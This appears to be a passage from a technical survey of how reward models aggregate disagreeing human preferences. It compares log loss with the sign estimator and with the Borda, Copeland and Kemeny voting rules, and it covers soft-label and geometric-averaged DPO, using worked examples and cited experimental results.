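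The discount matters when strong and weak raters want different things. Aouad and colleagues give a small example with two equally large groups and two features, which we'll call accuracy and brevity. The first group gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity −1, while the second gives accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But the second group has weaker preferences, so its votes vary more (0.207 against 0.141) and log loss gives it almost 50% more weight. The resulting reward model gives brevity 23% as much weight as accuracy and puts about 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

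### Counting wrongly ordered pairs

The sign estimator replaces log loss with a count of the labels for which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The size of the margin doesn't affect the count, so scoring the chosen answer 0.01 higher has the same effect as scoring it 10 higher.

To see why this recovers the order of average utility, take any pair and let D be the average utility of A minus that of B. One rater's own difference is D + e, and symmetry means that e and −e are equally likely. Two raters with opposite deviations vote for A with an average probability of

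½ [σ(D + e) + σ(D − e)]

If D is positive, D + e is greater than e − D, so σ(D + e) is greater than σ(e − D), which equals 1 − σ(D − e). The two terms in the brackets therefore add up to more than 1, and A gets more than half of the votes. If D is negative, the same argument gives B more than half. Ranking answers by average utility therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can have a lower expected number of wrongly ordered labels.

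The two groups in the example are symmetric about their average, so the sign estimator correctly gives brevity zero weight. Log loss gives the wrong weight on the same votes because it rewards matching the share of votes on every pair, which one list of weights can't do when raters differ. With an accuracy advantage of 1 and equal brevity, A gets 69% of the votes. If A is also less brief by 2, its share falls to 55%, although the average utility hasn't changed. Minimizing log loss changes the weight on brevity to fit such shifts, while the sign estimator only has to predict which response in each pair gets the majority.

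Economists have used the same count since 1975, when Charles Manski introduced it as the maximum score estimator. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as assuming only that the error in people's choices has a median of zero for any values of the features. Here the error combines a rater's random mistakes with that rater's departure from average tastes, and symmetry makes its median zero.

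The sign estimator needs more labels because it makes so few assumptions. Aouad and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of the weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. With log loss, halving it usually takes only four times as many, but the estimate may converge to the wrong weights when raters differ.

The count is also hard to minimize. It stays flat until a pair changes order and then jumps, so its slope tells a training algorithm nothing. Aouad and colleagues therefore train on a smooth version, which can also be read as a voting rule. For a vote for A, it amounts to

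1 − σ(λm)

where m is the margin. They raise λ from 1 to 15 during training, which turns the gentle curve into something close to a step. Unlike log loss, this curve flattens out on both sides. With λ at 1 and a margin of −5, a vote for A pulls with a force of 0.007, where log loss would pull with 0.993. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model hardly affects it any more, even if it comes from a rater with a serious objection.

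Smoothing can speed up learning. According to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020), a smoothed version from 1992 needs about six times as many labels to halve the error, instead of eight. But its inventor, the econometrician Joel Horowitz, says in *The ET Interview* (2024) that the estimator stays wrong even with unlimited data if the amount of smoothing is fixed. The curve therefore has to get steeper as the data grow. Aouad and colleagues stop at a steepness of 15 because they found that values just above 10 were enough in practice.

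A convex loss would be easier to train, but log loss, the obvious choice, brings back the original problem. Liu and colleagues show when minimizing log loss gives the same direction as the maximum score estimator. Normally distributed features help, but their conditions also require the share of votes on a pair to depend only on a single weighted sum of the features, which here would have to be the difference in average utility. The accuracy and brevity example breaks that condition, and differences between raters generally will too.

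The sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length, because doubling every score doesn't change any ranking. With linear utilities this matters little, because a developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With more general utilities, two reward models that rank all answers identically can produce different language models when used for training, because the gaps between their scores differ.

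### A test on simulated personas

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated raters because they needed to know the raters' average utility. The personas came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people in the US who answered over 500 questions about their personality, finances, politics and other topics. They chose half of the personas with a clustering method, to cover different kinds of people, and the other half at random.

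The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and asked which of two AI responses that person would find more helpful. They did this for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and recorded the model's exact probability for each choice. In one pair, a user complains about a mean boss. The model gave one persona an 85% probability of preferring the reply that asked further questions, and another persona a 50% probability.

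They then described each response by 2,880 features from another language model, fitted a list of weights to each persona, and treated the average of the 200 lists as the truth. Simulated raters drawn from the personas cast single votes, and each method had to recover the average from those votes alone.

With 200,000 votes, log loss gave weights that pointed 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41°. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from average utility fell from about 12–13% to 8%. The researchers also exaggerated the differences between personas by multiplying their variance:

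| Variance of the differences | Angle, log loss | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misordered, log loss | Pairs misordered, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Both methods order pairs better than one would expect from their angular errors. If responses differed equally in every direction, an error of 63° would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order. The actual figure is about a third of that, so much of the error must be in features on which responses rarely differ.

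It is less clear that the sign estimator won for the reason the theory gives. Two random personas differed by only ten percentage points on average in their chance of preferring a response. Multiplying the variance of their differences by 12 raised log loss's error by 11°, which suggests that most of the original 63° came from something other than those differences. It may be hard to learn 2,880 weights from single votes, or training with log loss may have stopped too early (its learning rate was a hundredth of the sign estimator's, though the researchers tuned both). A run with identical personas would help to settle this, but the researchers tested only larger differences.

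The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into groups, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group, and averages the results. This method, which requires knowing which votes came from the same rater, was tested with two, three, and five groups. It did better than log loss with two groups, but its results got worse with three or five. Each rater cast only five votes, which is very little information for assigning a rater to a group, so grouping might do better with more votes per person.

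The personas are an imperfect stand-in for people. Aouad and colleagues write that language models predicted the real participants' held-out answers with about 88% accuracy, but that figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the plain accuracy as 72%. In that project, the original participants also took part in new studies, and their digital twins largely failed to mimic them. For testing the sign estimator, individual accuracy matters less than whether the twins differ from one another as people do, especially whether some groups have unusually strong preferences on one side. Nobody has shown that the twins differ in these ways. The later conference version of Aouad and colleagues' paper adds tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than log loss.

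### When a minority has more at stake

Aouad and colleagues open with an example in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. The average utility is 0.7 − 3, or −2.3, so the option is harmful overall. The share of people who vote for it is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) = 0.512

The majority's preference is mild, so 27% of its members vote against the harmful option by chance, but 51% of all votes still favour it. Log loss gives the option a margin of +0.05. The sign estimator follows the majority of votes on a single pair, so it also picks the harmful option, even though the example is meant to show how log loss fails.

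The proof doesn't apply because the population isn't symmetric. The minority's utility is 7.7 below the average, and nobody's is 7.7 above it. Making the minority's loss larger would barely change the vote, because its members already vote against the option almost every time. Once more than 68.4% of people gain 1, most votes favour the option, whether the others lose 10 or 10,000.

On the five-rater panel, the sign estimator picks the same winner as log loss. That winner is A with hard labels, and B if each rater's stated probability is the chance of a vote for A. In the second case, the sign estimator agrees with average utility, but only narrowly. If the four unsure raters were 63% sure of A, it would pick A, although the average log-odds would still clearly favour B, at −0.49.

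When there are many different pairs, the sign estimator can favor a confident minority somewhat more than log loss does. Suppose answers differ in a single feature, by amounts that follow a standard normal distribution. A 70% majority values each unit of the feature at 1, and a 30% minority values it at −10. When two answers differ by only 0.1 units, the majority splits almost evenly, 52% to 48%, while 73% of the minority choose the answer with less of the feature, so the minority's preference wins. The majority's preference wins when the difference is larger than about 0.9 units. Log loss gives those pairs more weight, while the sign estimator counts every pair equally.

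The minority's preference should prevail on average utility if the minority makes up more than 9% of raters. The threshold is 28% under the sign estimator and 34% under log loss. The sign estimator corrects only a small part of the discount on strong preferences in this case, although it removes the discount's effect on the ranking completely when the population is symmetric.

No other loss could guarantee the right answer from the same data. In the opening example, 51.2% of people vote for the option, and the same share would vote for it in a population where everybody gains 0.047 from it. If each person votes only once, the two datasets look the same, yet the option is harmful in the first population and slightly beneficial in the second. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They describe a small minority that greatly values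 one answer and a majority that slightly prefers all the others, with the groups sized so that every comparison splits evenly. The minority's answer has the highest average utility, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others. If the best and worst possible answers differ by 10 units on the log-odds scale, and there are many answers, no method with one vote per rater can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

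Asking people twice would tell the two populations apart. If everybody gains 0.047, two votes by the same person match about 50% of the time. In the population with the harmed minority, they match 72% of the time, because the minority votes against the option both times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, turn this idea into a method that doesn't assume symmetry. If a rater chooses A in W out of d repeated comparisons, one of their estimators scores that rater as

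H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

and averages the scores over all raters. In the opening example, three repeats per person still give the harmful option a positive average, of 0.02. Four repeats bring it just below zero, and ten bring it to −0.18. That is the right sign, but it is still far from the true −2.3, because even someone who votes against the option ten times out of ten could have a much milder preference than −10.

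Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the smallest gap in average utility shrinks, and that no method can do fundamentally better. In their simulations, a randomized version that chooses the number of repeats for each rater by chance used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater on average. The simulated raters answered independently each time, but real raters may remember their earlier choices. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated questions by using how long each choice took, assuming that all raters have the same decision threshold.

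Aiyer and Shao likewise assume that every rater's judgements are equally noisy, so their method would treat a tired patient who votes inconsistently as someone with little at stake.

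## Voting rules that losses follow across many comparisons

Most of the calculations so far let training set each pair's margin independently. That isn't possible when a reward model scores three or more answers, because each margin is the difference between two scores. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 2 above C, then A must score 3 above C, whatever raters think of A and C. Training has to compromise between pairs, and the compromise can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one most raters prefer.

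### Two votes for red, three for blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| Pair | Votes | Best margin for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 to 0 | Unlimited, for red |
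| Blue against red | 3 to 2 | 0.41, for blue |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 | 0.41, for blue |

No set of scores gives every pair the margin that best fits its votes. If blue scores 0.41 above red and red scores far above green, then blue also scores far above green, although two of the five people prefer green to blue. Log loss on all 15 votes is lowest when red scores 0.31 above blue and blue scores 1.24 above green. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

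This happens because, when all scores are zero, each vote for a colour pulls its score up with a force of 0.5, and each vote against it pulls the score down with equal force. Red wins seven of its ten votes, so its net pull is +2. Blue wins six, for a net pull of +1, and green wins two, for −3.

An answer's Borda count is the number of votes it wins across all pairs. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. With three options, an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, which again gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2.

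If green were not an option, blue would beat red three votes to two. All five people prefer red to green, so green is never a sensible answer, yet including it makes red win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive and argue that a model should give the answer that a majority ranks first.

### When log loss follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that log loss ranks answers by Borda count in general. The main step is short. At the lowest loss, the slope for each answer's score is zero, which means that the wins the model predicts for the answer equal the wins it actually has:

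Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ (share of people who prefer i to j)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. The sum runs over all the answers, and comparing i with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left side rises as rᵢ rises, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

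The theorem assumes that training can set each answer's score independently, that data is unlimited, and that developers choose pairs uniformly at random. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates it for a finite number of votes, requires the same number of votes for every pair, and warns that the result may fail otherwise. In the colour example, red and blue tie if the red–blue pair appears exactly twice as often as each of the other two pairs, and blue wins if it appears more often than that.

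Preference data often has only one pair of answers per prompt, so there may be no third answer corresponding to green. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT fit the theorem better, because each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of its answers. But one network still produces all the scores, which violates the first assumption.

### Strength measured in places

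On a single pair, log loss with hard labels doesn't account for how strongly raters prefer one answer. Across many answers, the Borda count reflects a kind of preference strength, because a rater's influence on the result between two answers depends on how many places apart that rater ranks them. The two people who prefer red rank it two places above blue, which gives red four points over blue. The three who prefer blue rank it one place above red, which gives blue three points over red, so red wins by one point.

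Something similar could happen with the five-rater panel if there were four other answers, C to F. Suppose four raters rank the six answers A, B, C, D, E, F, and the fifth ranks them B, C, D, E, F, A. A then gets 20 points and B gets 21, so one rater outweighs the other four even though the loss uses no grades or confidence ratings.

The number of places between two answers is a poor measure of strength of preference, though, because it depends on which other answers are present. If a second, slightly worse shade of blue is added and everyone ranks it just below the first, the original blue beats red by 11 points to 9. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies, since one answer can appear in several paraphrases. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers who use it must decide how to measure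 similarity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count goes against both the majority and average utility. Answer *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer *b* is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*. But log loss ranks *b* first, because many of the people who prefer *b* to *a* rank *c* between them, which adds to *b*'s lead over *a*, while nobody who prefers *a* to *b* does.

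Average value and Borda count rank answers in the same order if people's differences from the average are independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The orders can differ when some answers are more divisive than others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option outside the top fifth had a value that was the same for everyone, while each option in the top fifth was worth either double or nothing, depending on a coin flip. These divisive options had a higher average value than the others, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which is much lower for them.

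Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring options that are widely accepted over options that are strongly supported. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last, so red is a reasonable compromise. Critics usually object that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three people who prefer blue pretend to like green better than red, red drops from 7 points to 5 and blue wins with 6. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled log loss can be strategyproof, but this example shows that their result can't cover raters who care only about which answer comes first.

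### The Copeland and Kemeny rules

Two other voting rules follow the majority more closely. The Copeland rule scores each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes.

| Rule | Result for the colours | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Red 7 points, blue 6, green 2 | Red |
| Copeland | Blue beats two colours, red one, green none | Blue |
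| Kemeny | Blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 votes; red, blue, green contradicts 5 | Blue |

A developer can get the Copeland rule without a new loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Each pair then counts as one win for the answer the majority chose, so the Borda count of the new labels is the Copeland score. This requires several raters per pair, because replacing a single vote with the majority's choice changes nothing. If one answer beats all the others, the reward model's score for it grows without limit unless the developer penalizes large scores.

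Both rules choose the answer that beats every other answer by majority vote, if there is one. Voting theorists call this answer a Condorcet winner. Suppose three people rank the colours red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. Every ranking of the colours therefore contradicts at least one majority, and the Borda and Copeland rules both declare a three-way tie. Small chance differences in training would then decide which colour the language model favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would instead train the language model to choose each colour a third of the time, using a method that does not give each answer a single score.

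### How a linear model can reverse a unanimous preference

When each answer has a free score, log loss at least respects unanimity. If every rater prefers A to B, then any rater who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to that answer. A therefore wins at least as many votes as B against every third answer, and every vote against B, so A has the higher Borda count.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They consider losses that depend on the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's score, and that can fall below their value at zero. If such a loss is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, then there are answers and raters for which the best linear model violates two conditions:

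- **Unanimity:** if every rater prefers A to B, A scores higher.
- **Majority consistency:** if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it does so.

The theorem covers log loss, hinge loss and exponential loss. Log loss violates majority consistency even with free scores, as the colours example shows, so the theorem's more surprising result is that unanimity fails.

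The proof starts with three answers, each with two features: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of raters want more of both features and rank the answers a, b, c. The other third want less of the first feature, don't care about the second, and rank the answers c, b, a. Log loss is then lowest when neighbouring scores are 0.47 apart. The only weights that produce those scores are 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

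Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c, called c′, is at (−ε, 2ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. The first group prefers c′ to c because c′ gains more of the second feature than it loses of the first. The second group also prefers c′ because it has less of the first feature. But with weights of 0.47 and 0, c′ scores 0.47ε below c.

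Training doesn't correct this, because c and c′ are so similar that their part of the loss stays close to 0.693 whichever one scores higher. To put them in the right order, the model would need to give the second feature more than half the weight of the first, and this would noticeably worsen the fit on all the pairs that raters dispute. With free scores, training could simply raise c′ and leave the other answers alone. (Ge and colleagues place c′ slightly differently, so that the argument works for every loss in the theorem.)

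An and colleagues' table of voting rules in *Differential Voting* seems to contradict this because it lists log loss as satisfying unanimity. This is true for free scores but not in general for linear ones. They also list the Kemeny rule as satisfying unanimity when it is limited to rankings that a linear model can produce, but Ge and colleagues have a counterexample.

### A rule that keeps both conditions

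Ge and colleagues first tried penalizing the model only when it contradicts the majority on a pair, instead of once for every contrary vote. This guarantees majority consistency but still not unanimity. No linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee unanimity, because it treats a 51% vote the same as a 100% vote. Sometimes no linear model can agree with every majority, so the rule must contradict at least one. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which, whichever majorities the rule contradicts, at least one of them could have been unanimous.

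They therefore add unanimity as a constraint. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. Find every pair on which all raters agree, and allow only rankings that respect those preferences.
2. Among the answers that some choice of weights could put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue down the list.

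The rule satisfies both conditions. It also ranks an answer first if a majority of raters do, and keeps a first-place answer first if a rater moves it up. A computer can check which answers could fill each place by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of answers.

The rule seems hard to use on ordinary preference data because it requires the majority's choice for every pair and information about which majorities are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, or first inferring each rater's complete ranking from a few choices. But when each pair has only one label, every recorded preference looks unanimous. They present the rule as a way to understand and compare methods, and don't claim that it outperforms RLHF in practice.

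### Bigger models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can fail even when reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum, as real ones are. It can fail for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, if their parameters stay within some finite bound. Three raters are enough to produce the failure in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers of a fixed size.

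The counterexamples get larger as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed answers, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Neither paper includes a search for one in a trained reward model.

Hollender and Kraiczy also explain the failure more simply. When raters disagree, the loss penalizes large margins, which limits how large the weights can become. They compare this limit to a budget, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences between answers have the most influence over how training uses it. The effect can appear even with a single rater if the developer sets the limit directly.

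Suppose the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater's order is a, c, b. If the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, log loss is lowest at weights of roughly 1.00 and 0.06, which rank b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve the large gap between a and the other answers, so training puts nearly all the allowed weight on the first feature.

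This suggests changing the data instead of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. The proof also assumes that at least two raters want different things and that the loss meets mild conditions, which log loss does. With such data, a rater's total loss depends only on the length of the model's weight vector and the angle between it and the rater's own. If the model got a unanimous preference wrong, a change of direction would bring its vector closer to every rater's and lower everyone's loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best.

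If the lengths vary, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new labels. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, but developers often train them together with the final weights, so the directions change during training.

Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, because large groups of people rarely agree completely. If the principles were helpfulness and low toxicity, for example, a failure of unanimity would give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

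Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, but it may not be desirable. If 51% of raters share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set entirely. If the first group shrank to 49% and the second grew to 51%, the model would have to adopt the second set instead. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two.

### Imitating Kemeny and Copeland with a loss

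An and colleagues propose losses that developers can use in ordinary training to follow the Kemeny and Copeland rules. Let y be 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. Their Kemeny loss is

σ(−ym/τ)

where m is the margin and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, the total approaches the number of votes that the scores contradict, which is what the Kemeny rule minimizes.

When a rater votes for A, the loss is 1 − σ(m/τ), the same formula as the smoothed sign estimator with λ = 1/τ. The method of Aouad and colleagues therefore approximates the Kemeny rule, limited to the rankings that the reward model can produce.

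The sign estimator can therefore also violate unanimity when scores are linear. It doesn't under the symmetry that its guarantee assumes, because its ranking then agrees with every majority.

The Copeland loss is

−y tanh(k(σ(m/τ) − ½)) + (γ/2)m²

The constant k controls how abruptly the first term levels off as the margin grows. The second term, with strength γ, keeps margins finite. An and colleagues reason that a Copeland loss should depend on which option wins a pair, not on the size of the margin.

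The formula doesn't quite do what its name suggests. If a share η of raters prefers A, the average of the first term is

−(2η − 1) tanh(k(σ(m/τ) − ½))

so a unanimous pair counts 50 times as much as one that splits 51 to 49. The Copeland rule counts them equally. When k is large and γ is close to zero, the tanh term becomes a step, and minimizing the total again minimizes the number of contradicted votes, which is the Kemeny rule. When γ is large and scores are free, all margins stay near zero, where the curve is almost straight, and the ranking follows the Borda count. For the colours, blue wins in the first case and red in the second.

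An and colleagues' result about the Copeland rule takes the model's scores as given. They prove that a smoothed score for each answer approaches the number of other answers it beats according to the model. The result doesn't show that training leads the model to agree with the raters' majorities.

The first experiment tested the losses on simulated votes about five, seven and nine options, with a separate, freely fitted score for each option. Some simulations had a consistent order of preference, while others had near-ties or cycles. Log loss often missed the Copeland winner when there were cycles or near-ties, while the Copeland loss found it whenever there was a stable majority. The Kemeny loss came much closer than log loss to the Kemeny ranking. In a second experiment, votes came from a mixture of groups with different preferences. Log loss often failed to choose the Condorcet winner,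 while the Kemeny loss always chose it.

These results are plausible for cycles and mixed groups, but log loss was also far from the Kemeny ranking when the options had a consistent order. This is odd because the Borda and Kemeny rankings should be identical if the simulated vote shares came from one value per option, as the description suggests. The gap may therefore come from how An and colleagues trained the scores or sampled the votes.

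Temperature shouldn't matter much either. If the scores are unconstrained and carry no penalty, multiplying the temperature and the scores by ten leaves the Kemeny loss unchanged, so any effect of temperature must come from the training procedure.

The experiments used neither human labels nor language models. An and colleagues acknowledge that they study the best possible scores for a whole population, not what happens when data is limited or when a language model trains on the scores.

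### Leaving out stated strength

If raters judge only the panel's pair, the Borda, Kemeny and Copeland rules all reduce to a majority vote, and A wins. With more answers, the Borda count also roughly measures how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. The Kemeny rule uses only the votes on each pair, and the Copeland rule also ignores the size of each majority.

Ignoring how strongly raters say they prefer a response spares developers from deciding how much each grade should count, and it may also be safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Strong feelings may come from a serious need or from fanaticism, and developers can't tell which from the grade alone.

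These voting rules disadvantage minorities with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users are wealthy and the only two answers are to mention the grant or leave it out, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all favour leaving it out. The other students may then never learn how they could afford to study, all to save the wealthy students a few seconds of reading.

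A developer can make the Kemeny loss account for the strength of preferences by weighting each vote's loss, as Wang and colleagues did with log loss. But the weights are again hard to choose, and raters again have an incentive to exaggerate.

Preference strength also matters to developers who don't want to maximize total utility. Halpern and colleagues compare two answers. The first is worth 2 to everyone, and the second is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness might prefer the first. The developer can't see this difference from votes alone, since each answer wins half of them.

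## Training on the share of votes instead of the majority's choice

When a developer labels a pair with the majority's choice, the panel's four votes for A and one for B become a hard label for A, the same label a unanimous vote would give. Training with log loss then keeps raising A's score relative to B's without limit. If the developer instead uses A's share of the votes, 0.8, as a soft label, training raises A's score only until it is 1.39 above B's, and it reduces any larger gap.

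A gets the higher score in both cases. But the language model later trains on those scores, and if the reward model was trained on the majority's choice, the language model can get as much extra reward for choosing A as if every rater had preferred it.

### Shares from only a few votes

Log loss depends only on the average label, so training on the share has the same effect as training on the five separate votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one of the votes at random each time the pair comes up also gives the same expected loss. The random draws only add noise to the gradient. For the gradient with respect to the difference between the two responses' scores, the variance of this noise is p(1 − p), where p is the share. That is 0.16 here, and zero when the raters are unanimous.

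Researchers compared training on majority labels, vote shares and random votes, using photographs that many people had sorted into categories. On new images, the log loss against the full distribution of human labels was 0.728 for majority labels, 0.510 for shares and 0.505 for random votes. Accuracy hardly changed (85.7%, 86.9% and 87.0%), so most of the benefit came from more realistic probabilities. When the researchers kept only five votes per image, random votes did slightly better than shares (a log loss of 0.560 against 0.586).

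Five votes give only a rough estimate of what a population prefers. If 80% of people prefer A, five raters split four to one for A 41% of the time. All five choose A 33% of the time. The share is then 1, and training on it pushes the margin up without limit, as a majority label does. These errors cancel over many similar pairs, but a reward model large enough to memorise individual pairs could learn them.

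Some developers avoid the problem by dropping disputed pairs, but an early experiment suggests that this can make reward models less accurate. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons of summaries that several people had judged. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and agreed 22 to 0 on another. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: one set with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a mixture of levels, and one selected at random. Training on the mixture gave the most accurate predictions of new choices, and training on low agreement gave the least accurate. Scores from the best model trained on the mixture also had a rank correlation of 0.74 with experts' ratings of relevance, compared with 0.51 for high agreement and 0.09 for low agreement.

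Gooding and Mansoor suspect that a reward model learns mainly superficial differences, such as bad grammar, from pairs on which all raters agree. They studied only summaries, and their random selection closely resembled the mixture. They trained all four models on hard labels, with one preferred summary per comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether vote shares would have made the low-agreement pairs more useful.

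### Multiplying the margin by 2p − 1

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, propose a different use of the share in DPO. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A, with p at least one half. Ordinary DPO compares the probability that the language model gives to A with the probability it gives to B. Geometric averaging replaces these with two blends:

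π(A)^p × π(B)^(1 − p) and π(A)^(1 − p) × π(B)^p

It does the same for the reference model. (Strictly, each blend needs a normalizing constant, which the researchers ignore.) Taking the logarithm of one blend divided by the other gives

(2p − 1) × (log π(A) − log π(B))

so the method simply multiplies the margin by 2p − 1. The loss becomes

−log σ((2p − 1)m)

When the vote is unanimous, the loss is the same as in standard DPO. When the vote is tied, the factor is zero, so the loss is 0.693 at any margin and the pair has no effect on training. An ordinary soft label of 0.5 does affect training, because it pulls any nonzero margin back towards zero. The table shows the pull towards A under each treatment. A negative number means that training lowers the margin.

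| Margin | 4–1, majority label | 4–1, share | 4–1, geometric | Tied, share | Tied, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 0 |

For the four-to-one vote, geometric averaging starts with the same pull as training on the share, but its pull never reverses. At a margin of 3 it pulls harder than the majority label, because its loss uses a margin scaled down to 1.8. Geometric averaging therefore reduces a disputed pair's influence early in training but does not limit the pair's margin.

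Furuta and colleagues argue that when two answers are equally good, forcing the language model to make them equally likely is an unnecessary change. That is reasonable for two good poems, but a tie also shows that a large margin between the answers is wrong. Reward models trained on MultiPref gave disputed pairs margins about as large as those of agreed pairs, and a loss that ignores ties can't correct this.

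In the experiments, versions of Google's PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, wrote competing answers and judged which answer was better. Each label was the probability that the model would pick an answer as the better one, averaged over the two orders in which the answers could be shown. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a smaller trained model beat PaLM 2-L.

| Data | DPO, hard labels | DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging |
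|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Geometric averaging performed best on all four datasets. But these results provide little evidence about disagreement between people, because the labels recorded one model's confidence, not people's votes. The same model's preferences also shaped both the smaller model's training and its scores.

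Of the three methods, soft labels produced the worst plans but predicted most accurately, on average, which of two plans the judge would prefer. Furuta and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a model starts out likely to give two kinds of answer, one with a low reward and one with a high one. Soft labels recover the rewards accurately, but the gap between them is too small to overcome the model's initial tendency to give the worse kind. Hard labels and geometric averaging exaggerate the gap enough to change the model's most likely answer. A developer could also widen the gap by multiplying accurate rewards by a constant, so the simulation doesn't prove that the soft labels are the problem.

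Hard labels can also work better when the labels are very noisy. *ADPO* (2025) compares hard and soft labels in 12 simulated settings, and hard labels do better in seven, including most of those with heavy noise.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

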